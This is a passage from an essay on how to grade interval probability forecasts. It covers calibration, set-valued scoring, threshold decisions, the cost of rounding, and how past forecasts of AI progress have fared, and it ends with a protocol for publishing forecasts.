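A grader therefore has to judge width as well. *Credal Prediction based on Relative Likelihood* (2025) rates machine-learning systems that predict credal sets by coverage (how often the set contains the true distribution) and by efficiency, which is higher for smaller sets. A system is among the best if improving it on one measure would make it worse on the other. Many systems can meet that standard, from those whose small sets often miss the true distribution to those whose large sets nearly always contain it, so a user still has to choose among them. For a question about AI in 2030, a grader can't check coverage directly, because only the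 outcome will be observed and not the true distribution.

A pass is also weak evidence that the interval was right for any individual question. Suppose a forecaster gives [0.20, 0.30] to 100 events, of which 50 have no chance of happening and 50 have an even chance. About 25 will happen, so the forecaster will probably pass, even though none of the events had a probability inside the interval.

### Calibration as an insurance premium

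Fröhlich and Williamson define calibration by losses instead of frequencies. They imagine a forecaster who also insures the user's losses, charging a premium equal to the worst expected loss under the forecast. The forecast is calibrated if this premium equals the worst expected loss under the distributions that generate the outcomes. Charging too much is the safer mistake, because an insurer who charges too little goes bankrupt.

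Their umbrella example shows that a forecast can score well and still lead to the wrong premium. When the chance of rain varies from 0.05 to 0.15, a cautious traveller carries an umbrella after reading either that interval or the single number 0.15, so the two forecasts get the same score. Carrying the umbrella costs 0.1 on a dry day, so the expected cost can reach 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.095. A premium based on the interval covers this cost, but one based on the single number is only 0.1 × 0.85 = 0.085, which is too low.

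The best-scoring forecast can also fail this test while a worse-scoring one passes. In the two-country example, the best policy was to carry an umbrella only on cloudy days, which a traveller does by following country A's probabilities everywhere. With those probabilities, the premium in country B would average 0.009 a day and the loss 0.027. The daily intervals score worse because a traveller who follows them carries an umbrella every day, but their premiums cover the losses in both countries.

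Fröhlich and Williamson saw the same pattern in their employment data. The set of 50 state predictions almost always led to a high enough premium, while some of the single models badly underestimated losses. A user who wants good advice may therefore need a different forecast from one who wants a warning that doesn't understate the losses from following it.

This kind of calibration can penalize excessive width only if the premium has to be exactly right for every possible user, in which case only the true set passes. If overcharging is allowed, [0, 1] also passes, because any set that contains all the true distributions leads to a high enough premium. Checking the stricter requirement means knowing the true set, which is possible for 50 states with thousands of records each but not for a transition that happens once.

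### How many questions it takes

Suppose one forecaster gives 0.50 to each of a long series of questions and another gives [0.45, 0.60]. If half the events happen, both are right, however many questions there are. The results could show that the single number is wrong and the interval right, but not the reverse, because 0.50 lies inside the interval.

How long it takes to discredit the single number depends on the true frequency, q. With n independent questions, the observed share typically misses q by about √(q(1 − q)/n), which is 0.05 for 100 questions. For an 80% chance of rejecting 0.50 at the usual 5% level, the grader needs about

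n = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84√(q(1 − q))) / (q − 0.5)]².

| True frequency | Questions needed to reject 0.50 |
|---|---|
| 0.60 | 194 |
| 0.55 or 0.45 | 783 |
| 0.52 | about 4,900 |

Even in the easiest case, at the far end of the interval, the grader needs almost 200 questions that all deserved the same forecast.

The table also assumes that the questions are independent, but questions about AI are not, since one breakthrough can settle a dozen of them at once. If every pair of outcomes has a correlation of r, n questions are equivalent to only n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, 194 questions are equivalent to about 9.6 independent ones, and adding more questions can never raise that number above 10. A grader who collects AI questions from a single year may never be able to tell the two forecasters apart by calibration.

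### Scoring answers that name several outcomes

Another way to compare the two kinds of forecaster is to have both name the outcomes they expect. In 2012, Marco Zaffalon, Giorgio Corani and Denis Mauá studied a score for such answers called discounted accuracy. An answer that names k outcomes scores x = 1/k if the truth is among them and 0 otherwise. A forecaster who always names one outcome scores 1 or 0 each time, so their average score is the share of answers they got right.

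Under plain discounted accuracy, naming several outcomes never has a higher expected score than naming the most probable one. The expected score of a set is the average of its members' probabilities, which can't exceed the largest of them. A forecaster who gives A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.45, 0.30, 0.10 and 0.15 expects a score of 0.45 from naming A and 0.375 from naming A and B.

*Credal Model Averaging for classification* (2014) gives the example of two doctors who can't tell which of two diseases a patient has. One guesses, and the other always names both. Each has an expected score of 1/2, so a hospital that earned money in proportion to the score would make the same average profit from either. But the guesser scores either 1 or 0 on each patient, and most hospitals would prefer the doctor who admits to not knowing.

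The remedy is to convert x into a utility that favours steady results. *Credal Classification based on AODE and compression coefficients* (2012) keeps the utility at 1 for a correct single answer and 0 for a wrong answer, and assumes that a pair of answers that includes the correct one is worth between 0.65 and 0.80. For such a pair, 1.6x − 0.6x² gives 0.65 and 2.2x − 1.2x² gives 0.80.

| Outcomes named | Plain score if correct | With 1.6x − 0.6x² | With 2.2x − 1.2x² |
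|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.48 |

With the first reward, naming A and B has an expected score of 0.75 × 0.65, or about 0.49, which is higher than the 0.45 for naming A alone. Naming all four outcomes is certain to be correct but scores only 0.36, so this reward, unlike calibration, penalizes uninformative answers.

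The size of the reward depends on the user's preferences. *Efficient Set-Valued Prediction in Multi-Class Classification* (2019) treats plain discounted accuracy as one member of a large family of such scores. *How Much Imprecision is Enough Imprecision in my Classifier?* (2026) proposes two procedures for finding out how a user trades accuracy against informativeness. A simple question of this kind is how likely a single answer must be to be correct before the user would accept it in place of a pair that is certain to contain the truth. The first formula suits a user who says 65%.

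On a yes-or-no question, a forecaster with the interval [0.45, 0.60] would answer "yes or no", and one with 0.52 would answer "yes". Answering "yes or no" always scores 0.65, so answering "yes" does better only if it is right more than 65% of the time. *Credal Model Averaging for classification* reports that an ordinary classifier was right only about 60% of the time on cases where the answer depended on the choice of starting probabilities. With two possible answers, that is better than the plain score of 0.50 for naming both but worse than 0.65.

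Converting both kinds of forecast to yes-or-no answers puts them on one scale, but it discards nearly all the numerical information. Forecasts of 0.52 and 0.98 both become "yes", as does [0.70, 0.90]. It also counts every mistake equally, although failing to prepare for a catastrophe is usually worse than preparing for one that never comes.

### Comparing forecasts at a threshold

A ministry with a specific decision to make can use its own costs to compare the two kinds of forecast. Suppose that preparing for scenario A wastes 50 if A doesn't happen, and failing to prepare costs 50 if it does. If A's true chance is q, the expected cost is 50(1 − q) with preparation and 50q without it, so preparing is better when q is above 0.50. The ministry can also pause and commission a study, at a total cost of s, that will show in time whether A will happen.

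A ministry that reads 0.52 prepares. One that reads [0.45, 0.60] pauses, because the interval straddles the threshold. The interval leads to the lower expected cost when

50(1 − q) > s, that is, when q < 1 − s/50.

If the pause costs 26, the interval forecast does better than the single number when A's chance is below 0.48. If the pause costs 20, the interval forecast does better when A's chance is below 0.60, which covers almost the whole interval. When the single number is below the threshold, the ministry doesn't prepare, and the interval forecast does better if 50q > s.

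This comparison unfairly favours the interval because it lets only the ministry that reads the interval pause. A ministry that reads 0.52 expects preparing to cost 24, so it should also pause if pausing costs less than that. A cautious ministry that reads the interval should pause only if pausing costs less than 27.5, the highest expected cost of preparing that the interval allows.

| Cost of a pause | Reader of 0.52 | Reader of [0.45, 0.60] | The interval does better if |
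|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | pauses | pauses | never, the costs are equal |
| 25 | prepares | pauses | q is below 0.50 |
| 27 | prepares | pauses | q is below 0.46 |
| 30 | prepares | prepares | never, the costs are equal |

The two forecasts lead to different actions only when the loss from a pause is between 24 and 27.5. A narrow interval therefore rarely helps a reader who uses a single number sensibly. An interval helps more when it is wide, or when the reader would otherwise take 0.52 as reason enough to go ahead.

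The comparison also measures the cost of wide intervals. If a forecaster always says [0, 1], the ministry pays for a pause every time. With a pause at 25, that is five times the expected cost of following a forecaster who correctly gives events a probability of 0.90. But luck affects this comparison as much as it affects calibration. Over 100 independent decisions with a pause at 26, following the interval costs 2,600. Following the single number costs 2,700 if 46 of the events happen and 2,250 if 55 do, and chance alone could easily account for that difference.

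### What rounding does to a forecast

*The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) tested whether the second digit of a forecast is only noise, in which case rounding it away would not reduce accuracy. The study used 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people made on 380 yes-or-no questions, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a certain date. The forecasts came from the Good Judgment Project, which won a forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency from 2011 to 2015.

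Friedman and colleagues divided the scale from 0 to 1 into bins and rounded each forecast to the middle of its bin. They used two bins to represent phrases such as "we judge that", three to represent low, medium and high confidence, and seven to represent the verbal scales that US intelligence agencies use. They then measured how much the rounding raised the average Brier score on each question. A higher score means lower accuracy.

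| Forecasters | Brier score before rounding | Seven official bins | Seven equal bins | Three bins | Two bins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.153 | 0.7% | 1.9% | 11.8% | 31.4% |
| Untrained, working alone | 0.189 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| Trained, working in groups | 0.136 | 0.8% | 3.3% | 17.8% | 48.6% |
| Superforecasters | 0.093 | 6.1% | 40.4% | 236.1% | 562.0% |

Rounding hurt the best forecasters most, but their large percentage losses come partly from dividing by very small penalties. Rounding a correct forecast of 0.99 to 0.93, the midpoint of the top bin when there are seven, multiplies its penalty by about fifty but adds only 0.005. The superforecasters' median loss with seven equal bins was 10.2%, a quarter of the mean. They still lost accuracy in all seven parts of the scale, including the part around one half, where the average loss was 1.8%.

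The average forecast was made 76 days before its question closed. Friedman and colleagues set aside 109,240 easy forecasts, which were within 5 percentage points of 0% or 100% and were made in the last two weeks before closing. They divided the rest into three equal groups by the time left, and rounding had broadly the same effect in each.

They also looked for the smallest number of bins into which forecasts could be rounded without a detectable loss of accuracy. It averaged 6.1 across questions and 11.3 across superforecasters. Those bins are about 0.16 and 0.09 wide, so the interval [0.45, 0.60] is about as narrow as the typical question could support. These are cautious estimates, because more data would reveal smaller losses. Practice and an hour of training were associated with finer distinctions, while education and numeracy made no clear difference.

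The study is strong evidence against making everyone use a few coarse categories, but weaker evidence against intervals. Rounding 0.47 and 0.58 to the middle of the same bin applies the same bins to every question, whereas an imprecise forecaster can give a narrow interval on one question and a wide one on another. A published interval also gives the reader more information than its midpoint alone.

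The result also can't settle questions about AI in 2040. Friedman and colleagues say that their data can't show how precision relates to accuracy over several years. They also analyzed only yes-or-no questions, so their results can't show how precise forecasts do when a list of scenarios turns out to be incomplete.

### How precise AI forecasts have fared

Forecasts of AI performance on benchmarks, or standard tests, have often been too low. Jacob Steinhardt tracked such forecasts from 2021 to 2023. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that results on MATH, a set of competition problems, fell in the far upper tail of what both AI experts and superforecasters had predicted. By the second year, machine-learning researchers were better calibrated, but superforecasters' predictions were still too low.

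The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, with 169 experts and superforecasters, had a similar result. By 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had closed. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the actual outcomes.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (general knowledge) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
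| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

A low probability for a particular score isn't always a mistake, since a forecaster has to spread probability over many possible scores. But here the results were all higher than expected, which is harder to excuse. The same forecasters were too optimistic about green technology. For example, they expected machines to capture 0.32 to 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Making every technology forecast more optimistic by a fixed amount would therefore have made some of them worse.

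Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that continued the current trend. Part of their error therefore came from a poor central estimate, and a wider interval would have hidden that problem without fixing it. Accuracy on the closed questions had almost no correlation with people's estimates of long-term risk, so readers can't tell from a good short-term record whose view of 2100 to trust.

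Forecasters who followed AI closely did better over one year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares the median forecasts of 421 people, most with some professional or academic experience in AI, with the results at the end of 2025. The median was almost exactly right on two of five benchmarks. The median forecast for the combined annualized revenue of three leading AI companies was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The median forecast for the share of Americans who would name computers or technological advancement as the country's most important problem was 2%, and the actual share was only about 0.6%.

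The institute's expert panel, LEAP, asks mostly about later dates, but one event it asked about has already happened. Murphy and colleagues reported in 2025 that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. In September 2026, as Live Science reported that month, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of these problems, about the equations of fluid flow. The event came early, but it doesn't contradict the forecast. A 60% chance by 2040 implies about 6% a year if the yearly chance is constant.

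The panelists still disagree widely. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, median forecasts on a hard programming benchmark were low, but a quarter of the superforecasters expected AI to score at least 60% on it by 2030. The institute hopes to learn which panelists are most accurate on such questions and what else they believe. It has also begun to repeat questions. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a 2026 survey that repeated a 2025 question from the panel's first round, about AI's effect on society by 2040.

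A calibrated forecaster should expect to make large revisions, so a large revision doesn't by itself show that the earlier forecast was too precise. For example, Daniel Kokotajlo's 27% for AI that matches top experts by 2028 gave way to his group's 35–65% in November 2026. If new evidence moves a calibrated forecast gradually from 0.27 until it ends at 0 or 1, the chance that it reaches 0.50 along the way is 0.27/0.50, or 54%. The November revision is therefore compatible with a well-calibrated earlier forecast, and it isn't an outcome that anyone can score that forecast against. A long series of revisions in the same direction would be more worrying, because the forecasters could have anticipated it.

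### How wide the intervals needed to be

Ranges for benchmark scores give the clearest answer, because a score falls either inside or outside a range. The table covers the four benchmarks in the Epoch AI survey that report percentages, with ranges extending 20 percentage points above and below the median forecast. Where two starting scores appear, the second is the record after OpenAI's o3 model raised it.

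| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Result | Median ± 20 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35 | 62 | 82 | 42–82 |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5 | 60 | 72.6 | 40–80 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55, then 71.7 | 88 | 80.9 | 68–100 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2, then 24 | 40 | 40.7 | 20–60 |

A margin of 20 points on each side is the smallest that covers all four results. But the ranges for SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath then include the scores that o3 had already reached, so the forecast loses one of its most useful claims, that scores on these benchmarks would improve over the year. A margin of 13 points would have covered three of the four results and still ruled out a standstill on any benchmark.

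The revenue forecast shows the same trade-off. A range from half the median to twice the median, or $8 billion to $32 billion, would have included the result and excluded the roughly $6.4 billion that the companies were earning at the start of the year. The result for public concern differed from its median forecast by a factor of 3.2. Applying that factor to revenue would have given a range from $5 billion to $51 billion, which includes a fall in revenue.

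It is harder to tell whether an interval contains the right probability for a single event, because a forecast of 2.3% isn't refuted when the event happens. We can still calculate how much doubt would have made the Olympiad result unsurprising. Giving a weight of 0.15 to a forecast that could be anything from 0 to 1, and the rest to the superforecasters' 2.3%, produces an interval of about [0.02, 0.17]. Raising the upper end to one half takes a weight of about 0.49. Using that weight throughout the tournament would have turned a 5% forecast for any other event into [0.03, 0.51], which is too wide to be of much use.

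All these widths come from hindsight. A forecaster who adopts a margin of 13 points because it worked for 2025 has to test it on later questions, and progress may be less regular by then.

### A protocol for publishing a forecast

Most difficulties in grading an interval are worse when people choose the rules after seeing the result. A forecaster can avoid that by publishing five things before the question opens.

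1. **The list.** Each scenario needs a date, a source and a judge, and D needs a line of its own. The judge also needs a fixed day for reading the source: Epoch AI changed the OSWorld result from 66.3% to 72.6% after publishing its analysis.

2. **The reserve.** The forecaster gives every entry a single number, including D. Someone who holds the full credal set for A, B, C and D can report 0.45, 0.30, 0.125 and 0.125. Of all the precise forecasts, this one has the smallest worst-case expected logarithmic penalty over the set, 1.24. Putting the whole 0.15 on D gives 1.30, because C might then turn out to be more likely than its 0.10. Leaving D at zero makes the penalty infinite.

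3. **The interval.** The forecaster states the lower and upper probability of each entry, here 0.45 and 0.60 for A, with a sentence on why the interval is that wide. The forecaster should also say whether it expresses one person's belief or the spread of several people's opinions.

4. **The rule for "none of these".** D happens if A, B and C are all false on the closing date. A question that breaks down is a different matter. The Epoch AI survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating for persuasion, and the median answer was 40%. OpenAI then dropped the category, so the question had no answer. That was one of 11 questions over a single year. The forecaster should say in advance whether such a question is void or goes to an outside panel that applies the old definition, and should publish the number of void questions.

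5. **The score.** The single numbers get the logarithmic score, next to a simple rival such as a continuation of the current trend. The interval gets the threshold comparison, with its costs stated. With a threshold of 0.50 and a pause at 26, a ministry that reads 0.45 for A does not prepare, and one that reads [0.45, 0.60] pauses. If A happens, the single number costs 50 and the interval 26. If A doesn't happen, the single number costs nothing and the interval still costs 26.

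One result of this kind proves very little, so the forecaster should use the same method on a batch of questions that close within a year, on subjects that don't all depend on the same breakthrough, and publish the average width of the intervals beside the scores. Readers can then see whether the intervals were wider on the questions where single numbers did badly. If the intervals are equally wide on every question, readers can't use their width to decide which forecasts to doubt.
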